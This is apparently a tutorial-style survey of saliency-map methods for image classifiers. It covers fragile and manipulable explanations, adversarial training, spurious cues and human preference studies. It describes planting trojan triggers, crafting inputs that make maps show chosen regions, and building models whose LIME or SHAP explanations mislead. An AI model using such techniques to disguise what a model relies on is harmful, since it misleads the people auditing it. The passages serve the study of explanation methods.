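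For a network like this one, DeepLIFT's sensitivity can be derived from the method's formula without an experiment. Nielsen and colleagues also call DeepLIFT's rescale rule equivalent to gradient times input, although they treat the two differently in their table. The equivalence fails here because of the constant inside the ReLU.

In its discussion of evaluation, the tutorial uses "sensitivity" in a second sense, to mean how much a map changes when the input changes insignificantly. A good method has low sensitivity in this sense.

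### Maps for other classes, and practical advice

Nielsen and colleagues tested whether maps depend on the class they are meant to explain. They used seven methods to compute maps of the same picture for several target classes, then measured the rank correlation between each map and the map for the true class. Most methods gave similar maps whatever the class, and Grad-CAM was the exception.

This comparison uses so few pictures that it is more an illustration than a measurement. Its result for guided backpropagation agrees with larger experiments by Sixt and colleagues, but Nie and colleagues found that the plain gradient's map changed greatly with the class. Discarding signs can also make maps look alike. For example, if a network's two class scores are y and −y, their gradients are opposites, but the absolute values of those gradients are identical. The comparison also keeps the picture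 fixed and changes only the class being explained, so it doesn't directly test how maps respond to an attack.

The tutorial's practical advice is cautious:

- Gradient-based methods are cheap, although integrated gradients and SmoothGrad may need 50 to 200 steps.
- Users who care most about stability should prefer gradient-based methods to those that alter the input, which are less stable.
- Nobody agrees on the best baseline, so it is hard to recommend methods that need one as an accurate account of a prediction.
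- Users should not judge a map by eye alone, nor assume that the available measures of quality are reliable.

Nielsen and colleagues also point out that people don't see images as single pixels, though most saliency maps score each pixel separately. In the long run, they want researchers to build networks that are explainable from the start.

### Maps that change while the prediction stays the same

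Gradient-based methods are only relatively preferable, because their maps can be very unstable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet pictures that the network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, even though the predicted class was the same and the network's confidence barely changed.

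Changes designed to disturb the map had a much larger effect. In one example, the highlights moved from a truck to a cloud above it while the network still predicted "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy.

The result for random changes is less alarming than it sounds. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the maps kept much the same overall shape and changed only in small patches. Counting the top 1,000 pixels out of roughly 50,000 lowers a map's score even if a highlight moves by only one pixel. Someone who reads a heat map by regions might notice little difference.

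In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed that a barely visible change to a picture can also produce a map chosen in advance. In one case, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. They tried six methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, on 100 images each with VGG-16. Every picture kept its predicted class, and the median change in the network's outputs was about 0.001. They got comparable results with three other networks and with CIFAR-10. Kindermans and colleagues had earlier made a cat appear in the map of a digit, but they had to adjust the network's constants, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues left the network unchanged.

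Developers can also build deceptive models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that methods like LIME can give unfaithful explanations.

### Curvature, and smoothing as a remedy

Dombrowski and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction stays the same as an input moves along a flat region. Where the surface curves sharply, a short move along it can greatly change the gradient's direction while the output stays constant.

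In the small network, the surface where the output is 2 is a line, which is horizontal (x2 = 1) as long as x1 is at least 1. At (1, 1) it bends because a ReLU switches, and the gradient turns by about 18 degrees. Deep networks have a great many such bends. Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of features matters, because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits their finding that maps of the small CIFAR-10 pictures were more stable than those of ImageNet photographs.

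To make the curvature measurable, Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(β·z))

A large β makes the curve almost identical to a ReLU, and a small β rounds off the corner. They prove that, where the gradient doesn't get too close to zero, the maps of two inputs p and q with the same output satisfy

|h(p) − h(q)| ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

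Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, C depends on the network's weights, and d is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface. On a winding surface, this distance can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two pictures that look the same may still have very different maps. Reducing β lowers the limit on how much the maps can differ.

The remedy, β-smoothing, keeps the ReLUs for the prediction and uses softplus only to compute the map. A β of about 1 worked well. In the small network with β = 1, the gradients at (1.03, 1) and (0.97, 0.99) become (−0.61, 2.38) and (−0.63, 2.38), so the jump almost disappears. For a network with a single ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that β-smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies, if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. In deeper networks the two methods' maps look similar, but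 β-smoothing takes one pass, while SmoothGrad takes 10 to 50. Smoothing recovered the original maps of manipulated pictures, and the smoothed maps were also harder to manipulate directly.

The drawback of smoothing is that the map describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction. For example, x1 has no local effect at (2, 1), but its smoothed score there is −0.32.

Ghorbani and colleagues stress that unstable maps don't prove the methods wrong. If the gradient changes between two inputs, a method that reports both values is working correctly, and the instability comes from the network. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, make a related criticism of the usual stability measures, which largely ignore differences between the network's outputs for the two inputs. Such measures may reveal weaknesses in the network rather than in the method. They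 also give a perfect score to a program that returns the same map for every picture.

### Why adversarial training gives cleaner maps

If the instability comes from the network, one can try to change the network through adversarial training. This method alters each training picture, within a fixed limit, to increase the network's error as much as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. It is meant to protect predictions from such changes, but in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed that the gradients of these networks also matched human perception much better, and called this an unexpected benefit.

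They explain it by the features the network learns to use. Suppose one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features leans towards the label by 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 1. The average of the weak features points to the right label about 99.9% of the time, so a classifier with ordinary training will rely on it. But shifting every weak feature by 0.6 against the label reverses the lean, and the average is almost always wrong. A classifier that has to withstand such changes must ignore the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

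A gradient map of the ordinary classifier would spread thinly over 100 features, while a map of the robust one would have a single bright feature. The second map is cleaner, but both are correct because the two classifiers use different features.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, give a mathematical reason for the sparse maps. If every feature can move by up to ε, the score of a linear model can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same length, but the absolute values sum to 4 for the first and 2 for the second. Concentrating the weight on one feature therefore halves the largest change an attack can make to the score. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained in a way closely related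 to adversarial training. The proof applies in the limit, as the data and the network grow and the permitted change shrinks to zero. Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same tendency.

Another account concerns the resemblance between a map and its picture. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, define robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier without a constant, this distance is

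|x·w| / |w|

where w is the list of weights, which is also the gradient. For the input (3, 4), the weights (1, 0) put the boundary at a distance of 3. The weights (3, 4) put it at 5, the largest distance possible, and the gradient is then a copy of the input. Greater robustness therefore means a closer resemblance.

For neural networks, the relation between robustness and a saliency map's resemblance to the input holds only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness on MNIST and ImageNet by penalising large gradients of the training error. The typical resemblance increased with robustness, though it levelled off on MNIST. They warn against equating resemblance with interpretability. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces maps that can look like the input without explaining the network's decision.

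Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) compare gradients with the decision boundary in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary and so shows which features separate the classes. In a ReLU network, the gradient may be perpendicular only to the extension of a boundary that bends away before it gets near the input. They prove that if the gradient changes slowly around the input, it can't differ much from the perpendicular to the nearest real boundary.

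They compared the two directions on ImageNet with ResNet50. The average distance between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find was 8.48 for the ordinary network and 0.41 to 2.25 for three adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training also makes gradients smaller, which may explain some of this drop, because two short vectors are close together even if they point in different directions.

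Wang and colleagues also use the boundary to improve maps of ordinary networks. Their method, boundary-based integrated gradients, uses a nearby input on the boundary as the baseline instead of a black image. On the ordinary network, the share of the scores inside the box around the object rose from 0.50 with standard integrated gradients to 0.54 with their method. On a robust network, it rose from 0.65 to 0.74. They acknowledge that boxes are an imperfect standard.

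### Cleaner maps and faithfulness

None of these accounts shows that adversarial training makes an attribution method more faithful. They are about what the network uses and how smoothly its output varies. A cleaner map of a robust network also can't explain the decisions of the ordinary network that the robust one replaced.

More robustness doesn't always bring better-looking maps either. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with independent estimates of the direction that makes a picture more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then declined. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's idea that sensible gradients reflect a hidden model of the data. A survey, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), noted that no one had yet studied in depth how robust networks relate to human cognition. For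 data other than images, robust features need not be ones that people can recognise, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cautions that adversarial training can even make explanations less faithful there.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured several properties separately on three image datasets. Adversarial training concentrated the saliency scores on fewer pixels and made the maps more stable under added noise. But it worsened a measure that compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores. For plain gradients on pictures of clothes, this measure rose from 11.03 to 13.12, where lower is better. An adversarially trained network's class scores change less, so its maps can do worse on this measure without changing more.

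Bhusal and colleagues reduced the figure to 11.77 by blurring the feature maps in an early layer during adversarial training. They report that the blurring didn't reduce faithfulness on the ROAD test. This is a weaker claim than saying that robust training improves faithfulness. Accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone and to 66.6% with blurring added.

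### EvalAttAI

Several members of the tutorial's team later tested directly whether robust networks have more faithful maps. To avoid the artefacts of deletion tests, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) don't remove any pixels in *EvalAttAI*. They multiply the map by 0.1, add it to the picture, run the network and repeat the step several times. The faster the accuracy falls, the more faithful they consider the map. As a control, they add random noise instead of a map.

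They tested six methods on CIFAR-10 and three sets of small medical images (colon tissue, skin and blood cells). The networks were an ordinary ResNet18, a ResNet18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which represents its weights as probability distributions instead of single numbers. Only plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently beat the random control. Robust networks had no general advantage, although their maps look more plausible. The Bayesian network did consistently better than the other two with plain gradients, but not with every method.

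The deletion and insertion tests gave contradictory results on the same networks. On the ordinary ResNet18, Grad-CAM was the only method worse than random at deletion and the only one better than random at insertion. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that both tests may be unreliable, and recommend plain gradients as the main method. That recommendation conflicts with the tutorial's table, which rated guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM as faithful and plain gradients as unfaithful.

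The design of EvalAttAI favours plain gradients, however. For a small step of a given length, no direction changes a network's output faster than the gradient, so a test that moves the picture along the map favours maps that resemble the gradient. Methods that measure contributions from a baseline measure something different, so they should be expected to do worse. The size of the scores also matters, because larger scores change the picture more.

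Adding the gradient of a class score to the input normally raises that score. In the small network at (1, 2), adding 0.1 times the gradient raises the output from 5 to 6. A fall in accuracy therefore suggests that the software used the gradient of the training error, which tends to point the other way, or dropped the gradient's signs.

Comparing networks is difficult because those that resist small changes should lose less accuracy when inputs are changed along any map, even a perfectly faithful one. Nielsen and colleagues divide by the result for random noise, but this corrects the problem only if a network resists noise and designed changes equally well. The experiment gives no reason to think that robust networks generally have more faithful maps, but it can't rule that out.

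### Recent work on stable maps

Some recent methods try to guarantee stability instead of only measuring it. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) treats a saliency map as a set of pixel labels, computes maps for many noisy copies of the input, and gives each pixel its most common label. If that label is common enough across the copies, the method can certify that no input change below a certain size will alter it. The certificate applies to this combined map, not to the map of the original input.

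Other researchers reduce curvature without the extra computation of adversarial training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports more stable maps from training choices that indirectly smooth the network. It extends the approach to attention-based maps in transformers by replacing the softmax in the attention layers.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) changes the attribution method instead. Its stability tests include a search for small input changes that alter the map but not the prediction, because random noise can't cover every direction in which a picture with thousands of pixels can change. On ImageNet, the new method was on average about 90 times as stable as the next best.

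Even a gain of that size is weak evidence that the network relies on sensible features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for keeping maps stable without ensuring that the network uses the right features. It proposes training for both by adding a term that pulls explanations towards features marked in advance as relevant.

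## Whether maps reveal a cue that researchers planted

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) reported one of the best-known successes of saliency methods. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the class score back to the pixels, to inspect an image classifier that told horses from cars. The map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class than the other. The classifier had apparently learned a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection with it.

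Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that this account combines two separate observations, that the map was bright at the watermark and that the watermark was linked to the class. Neither observation shows that the map would have been dark there if the classifier had ignored the watermark.

To test whether a saliency map reveals a cue that a network relies on, researchers can plant a cue that predicts the label in the training data. They confirm that the trained network uses the cue, then check whether the map highlights it. A full test also needs a second network that has no reason to use the cue. If both networks' maps highlight the cue equally, the highlighting is not evidence that the first network relies on it.

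### A background that gives away the class

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a cue that filled most of the picture. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell the animals apart. The network could also tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the background, though it may have used the animals too.

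They compared the maps from 15 methods with two ideal maps, using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. One ideal map places all the attribution on the background and none on the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. The other ideal map weights the background by the method's own map of the same scene without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this one, with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scoring highest. Random maps scored almost zero.

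Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a spurious background. But a method can easily score well on the second comparison. An edge detector draws the same bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them, so it would match its own ideal map everywhere except on the dog. The scores also come only from networks that had learned the background, so we can't tell from them how bright the bamboo would be for a network that ignored it.

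The methods did worse with another planted fault. The researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared maps of the same mislabelled picture from a network trained with the wrong label and one trained with the right label. The SSIM between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have trouble finding the mislabelled pictures from their maps.

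Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw dog pictures with a network's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for the one that relied on the background. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the faulty network did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

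### A cue that changes places

In real photographs, the informative part can be anywhere. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST to study this. Each image has a block containing a handwritten digit, which determines the class, and a block containing a square with two diagonals, which is the same for every class. The digit block is above the other block in some images and below it in others.

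The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the ordinary networks' fault feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places that are informative in other images. They prove that leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on a simplified version of the data.

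A two-feature model shows how leakage can arise. Let t be the evidence in the top block and b the evidence in the bottom block. In each image, one of them is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other is 0. The model

y = t + b

classifies every image correctly. Its gradient is always (1, 1), so the empty block is as bright as the informative one. The gradient is still correct as a measure of sensitivity, since adding evidence to the empty block would change the output. It is wrong only as an account of where this image's evidence came from. Gradient times input gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) for images of the positive class, which is the right answer to that question in this model.

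Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on four ordinary image datasets, where nobody knows which pixels matter. They adapted ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to compare both ends of the ranking:

DiffROAR = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k%

A random ranking gives zero on average, and a negative value means the pixels with small gradients were more useful than those with large ones. Simple fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers had positive values at every level of removal. Shah and colleagues report that ordinary networks can still badly violate the assumption, while adversarially trained networks satisfied it reasonably well. BlockMNIST is stronger evidence than ROAR because ROAR evaluates a new network.

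### Rules that involve several objects

A network may also combine cues. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that detects a baseball bat by looking for a hitter and a glove. Their benchmark, SMERF, replaces these with a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, placed at random on a black background. The researchers choose the labels to teach a network a rule such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present". They tested whether each network had learned its rule, and its accuracy was at least 90% on every combination of objects.

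They tested seven rules, two of which were simple and depended on a single object. The other five were complex, and most of them depended on different objects in different images. A method succeeded on a combination of objects if more than half of its total attribution fell on the relevant ones.

| Methods | Simple rules | Complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeconvNet, guided backpropagation | Failed on every combination with both relevant and irrelevant objects | Remained weak |
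| Integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Mostly succeeded | Close to the threshold on average |
| Grad-CAM, Deep SHAP | Succeeded on average | Dropped well below their results on simple rules |

Only DeepLIFT with the rescale rule succeeded on every combination for both simple rules. For the complex rules, only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination, and it did so for just one rule. Methods put more of their attribution on irrelevant objects as the number of objects grew, even when the rule stayed the same. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods, highlighted practically every object whatever the rule was, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

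The threshold is harder to meet on noisy maps than it sounds. The large box covers 100 of the picture's 4,096 pixels. If each of them scores 1 and every other pixel scores 0.03, the box is 33 times as bright as its surroundings but receives only 45% of the total score, so the method would fail even though a person would spot the box at once. Kim and colleagues also measured how well the brightest pixels overlap with the relevant objects. The average overlap was again below their threshold for every method on the complex rules, so the drop does not come from faint noise alone.

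The complex rules raise another difficulty, because "relevant" has more than one meaning. Under one rule, the answer is 0 if the large box is present without the small one, and if the large box is absent, the letter decides, with B giving 1. For a picture with the large box and a B, Kim and colleagues count only the box as relevant. Suppose the network outputs 0 for an empty picture, 1 for the letter alone, 0 for the box alone, and 0 for both together. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for the letter and −0.5 for the box, so a method that calculates them perfectly puts half of its attribution on the letter, which the benchmark counts as irrelevant. Almost every method had its worst result on this kind of picture. Part of the failure is therefore a disagreement about what "relevant" means, although a user who wants to recover the rule has the same problem whatever the cause.

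On more realistic pictures, with baseball stadiums instead of a black background, every method's worst-case results fell far below the threshold, even for the simple rules.

### Triggers planted in large networks

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 methods on full-sized image networks with planted faults called trojans, which make a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. In one case, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network label the photograph "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. The researchers planted this kind of trigger by pasting a patch of 64 × 64 pixels into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changing the label. They blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't just learn to detect a sharp outline.

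The researchers gave the methods a considerable advantage by testing them on 100 pictures that already contained a trigger patch. They correlated each map's pixel scores with the patch's true position and used an edge detector as the baseline. On ResNet50 and VGG19, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods based on changing the input did modestly better than the baseline on average, and the rest did not.

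Another way to score such maps is by their average distance from the true mask, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. By this measure, most of the 16 methods usually scored better than the edge detector, but all except occlusion nearly always scored worse than a blank map. However, the measure strongly favours blank maps. A patch covers about 8% of a picture, so a blank map's average distance is about 0.08. A map with scores of 0.5 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has an average distance of 0.13, even though it correlates perfectly with the mask. The correlation results are therefore better evidence against the methods.

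They have limits too. A network might recognise the smiley by its eyes and mouth, in which case a faithful map would leave most of the patch dark. The square patches may also favour occlusion, which hides square regions. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion struggles with sets of features and with very small or very large ones. They also note that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than natural faults. But their benchmark has only 12 trojans, and they say it isn't clear how strongly a failure on it counts against a method.

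Casper and colleagues object more generally that an attribution describes how the network treats an input the user already has, so it can't reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from the data. If the data do contain the trigger, the user could find the fault by looking at the network's answers. For example, a developer who has photographs with smileys will notice that the network calls them bullfrogs. The researchers therefore prefer methods that generate trigger images from scratch, but these also had limited success. Even with the best of them, people picked the right trigger from eight options less than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The two kinds of method were also tested differently, so the results don't directly show that one is better.

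The objection is strongest for faults that cause visible errors. In the horse pictures, the watermark would help a classifier give the right answer, so it would have high accuracy on a test set with the same watermark, and its answers wouldn't reveal the problem. A map might draw someone's attention to the corner of the picture, but that helps only if the map works for a person who doesn't yet know about the cue.

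### Cues that the user does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) again trained networks that verifiably relied on planted cues, but judged the explanations from the position of someone who doesn't know the cue. Besides feature attribution, they tested explanations based on concepts and on influential training examples. All three types were ineffective at detecting unknown cues, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

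Blur is a problem for any method that gives each pixel a score. If the map highlights the background, the network might be using its colour, texture, objects or blur, and the map looks the same in each case. A user can test for blur by sharpening the picture and running the network again, but only someone who already suspects blur has much reason to try this.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution methods sometimes indicated that a network depended on a spurious cue when it did not. These false alarms matter as much as missed cues, because a developer may spend time removing a feature that did no harm. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on unknown cues, and argues more hopefully that some of them may be effective at this task.

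### The watermark, with controls

Clark and colleagues studied the watermark again and added the missing controls. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three versions of the data. In the confounded version, a pale translucent logo with text appears on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helps to predict the class. In the balanced version, it appears on half of the pictures of each animal, so it does not help to predict the class. The third version has no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five initializations for each split.

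The table shows how well the networks separated dogs from cats, measured by the percentage of dog-cat pairs in which the network gave the dog the higher "dog" score (the area under the ROC curve).

| Training data | Confounded test pictures | Balanced test pictures | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

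The networks trained on confounded data clearly relied on the watermark, because their performance dropped sharply when it stopped predicting the class. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then made maps for every test picture with and without the watermark. They used the DeconvNet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based way to estimate SHAP scores) and two versions of LRP. For each map they computed the watermark's relative importance:

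RIW = average absolute score of the watermark's pixels / average absolute score of all pixels

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels are twice as bright as the average pixel. These are the averages for pictures of cats:

| Method | Watermark predicted the class | Watermark was uninformative | Watermark never appeared in training | Predictive in training, absent from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
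| DeconvNet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Edge detector | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The watermark is bright whenever it is present, even if training gave the network no reason to use it, and it is brightest for networks trained without watermarks. Clark and colleagues quantified this with R², the share of the variation in RIW that a factor accounts for. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method, while whether it had been predictive or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% or 3%.

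They conclude that the scores depend far more on conspicuous structure in the picture than on what the network has learned. On this view, LRP would have highlighted the watermark in the horse pictures even if the classifier had not used it. The map prompted Lapuschkin and colleagues to look at the watermark, but the evidence of a problem came from how the watermark was distributed between the classes.

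The 3% figure applies only to the comparison between predictive and uninformative watermarks. With the third group included, training accounted for 8% to 31% of the variation. The maps therefore did depend on training, but they would mislead someone looking for spurious cues, because they gave the watermark the highest scores in the networks trained without watermarks, which had never learned the cue. Those high scores may be partly correct, since these networks did worse when watermarks appeared, which means the watermark disturbed their output. But a user can't tell from the maps whether a bright watermark is a learned shortcut or an unfamiliar disturbance.

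Despite the low R², RIW was consistently higher when the watermark had been predictive than when it had been uninformative, and with 1,440 test pictures the difference was highly statistically significant. It is small compared with the variation from picture to picture, so a single map gives almost no evidence of it. Someone could detect it by averaging over many maps, but would need a comparison network trained on balanced data, and a developer who can make balanced data already knows about the cue.

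In another experiment, the researchers reversed the brightness coding so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now made its area of the map darker instead of brighter, even for networks that relied on it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is the familiar effect of a zero baseline, since a white watermark is close to zero in the reversed coding. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark.

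Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with a cue that has no edges. They darkened half of the animal pictures in a dataset and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, then measured how much of the attribution went to the lightness channel. Four of the five methods gave that channel more attribution in lighter test pictures, whatever the training data. The fifth, the DeconvNet, gave altered lightness more attribution only when lightness had predicted the class. A good method should behave this way, but the effect was slight, and the DeconvNet did not do so with the watermark.

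The study does not rule out saliency methods entirely. It did not test Grad-CAM or occlusion, although occlusion had done best on the planted triggers. Occlusion may separate the cases better because hiding the watermark and running the network again measures its effect on the output directly. The researchers also discarded the signs of the scores. The watermark should get mostly positive scores for "dog" if the network treats it as evidence for that class, but it may get a mixture of signs if the network only has to filter it out. The researchers used default settings and one type of network, and did not control how informative the animals themselves were. They acknowledge that they can't completely rule out the effects of training.

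### Features that help without predicting anything

A network trained on the balanced pictures may classify them more accurately by responding to the watermark. If the logo covers part of a dog's face, the network can recognise the face better by compensating for the logo. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. It is not associated with the target, but the model can use it to remove noise from a feature that is.

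Suppose the target is a signal, and the model sees two features:

x1 = signal + noise
x2 = noise

If x1 is the signal plus noise, x2 is the noise, and the two are independent, then x2 alone carries no information about the target. But the best model is y = x1 − x2, which recovers the signal exactly. With a signal of 3 and noise of 2, the input is (5, 2) and the output is 3. The gradient is (1, −1), and gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of zero all give (5, −2), so every one of these methods gives x2 a substantial score.

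Clark and colleagues regard this as a failure. They follow Wilming and colleagues (2022), who hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. A developer who sees a high score for x2 may mistake x2 for a spurious cue and remove it. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, removing x2 lowers the correlation between the model's output and the target from 1 to about 0.71. Clark and colleagues raise the same concern about a model that uses race or sex only to remove their influence from its predictions of reoffending. Deleting those features could make the model less fair.

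A faithful map should give x2 a high score, because the model uses it. Setting x2 to zero in the example changes the output from 3 to 5. A map that left x2 dark would reflect the data rather than the model, so in terms of faithfulness the score of −2 is not an error. But even a perfectly faithful map can't distinguish a suppressor from a spurious cue, since the model uses both. Deletion tests can't either, because removing either one changes the output.

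The data can be used to tell them apart. Testing x2 alone would show that it is not associated with the target, and counting watermarks in each class would provide the same check for the photographs. Suppression also can't be the main reason for the bright watermarks in Clark and colleagues' maps, because the watermark scored lowest in the networks trained on balanced data, where compensating for an uninformative watermark would have helped most among the three groups.

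## Which explanations people prefer: the Jeyakumar study

Most people who receive an explanation of a network's decision can't check it by deleting pixels or planting a cue. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked such people which explanations they preferred. They collected 4,970 valid responses from 455 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In three of the four tasks, the favourite was a set of similar examples from the network's training data, rather than a saliency map.

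### Six methods, four tasks

For each task, Jeyakumar and colleagues trained a convolutional network and ran a separate study. Each question showed an input, the network's predicted class, and explanations from two methods. The participant chose the explanation that better explained the prediction. The F1 score in the table is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

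| Task | Data | Classes | F1 score | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 87.8% | 15 |
| Text | Tweets from Sentiment140, positive or negative | 2 | 83.5% | 12 |
| Audio | One-second spoken keywords | 10 | 90.2% | 6 |
| Heartbeats | Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | 5 | 86.2% | 12 |

Five of the methods mark parts of the input: LIME, Anchor, SHAP, Grad-CAM++ and saliency maps in the narrow sense. The sixth, ExMatchina, shows training examples. Only the image task used all six. The researchers left saliency maps and Grad-CAM++ out of the text task, and LIME and Anchor out of the audio and heartbeat tasks, because these methods were hard to adapt and a poor adaptation would have disadvantaged them. For audio and heartbeats, the researchers treated each recording as an image one pixel high and marked stretches of its waveform in colour. Participants in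 the audio task watched a video in which a bar moved across the waveform as the sound played.

The researchers discarded responses from anyone who finished faster than a person could read the questions. They also asked participants whether they agreed with each prediction, without showing the true label, and removed those who got 20% of these questions wrong. Few laypeople can read an ECG, so for heartbeats the researchers gave the true label and asked only whether the network was correct. A participant could pass that check by comparing the two labels, without understanding the heartbeat.

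### How ExMatchina finds its examples

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys several forms of explanation by example. Some methods find the closest training example that the network puts in a different class, and others find the training examples that most influenced the network. ExMatchina finds the examples most similar to the input. Jeyakumar and colleagues wrote it because they found no openly available software for explanation by example.

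ExMatchina runs the input x and every training example t through the network and records the activations A after the last convolutional layer. It then compares the two lists of activations by their cosine similarity:

similarity(x, t) = Σ over i of A_i(x)·A_i(t) / (|A(x)| · |A(t)|)

where |A| is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional. ExMatchina shows the training examples with the highest values.

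The small network has no convolutional layer, but its three hidden units can take the layer's place. For the input (2, 1), the activations are (3, 1, 0). Suppose the training data consist of four other inputs:

| Training example | Activations | Similarity to (2, 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | (3, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 0.89 | 0 |
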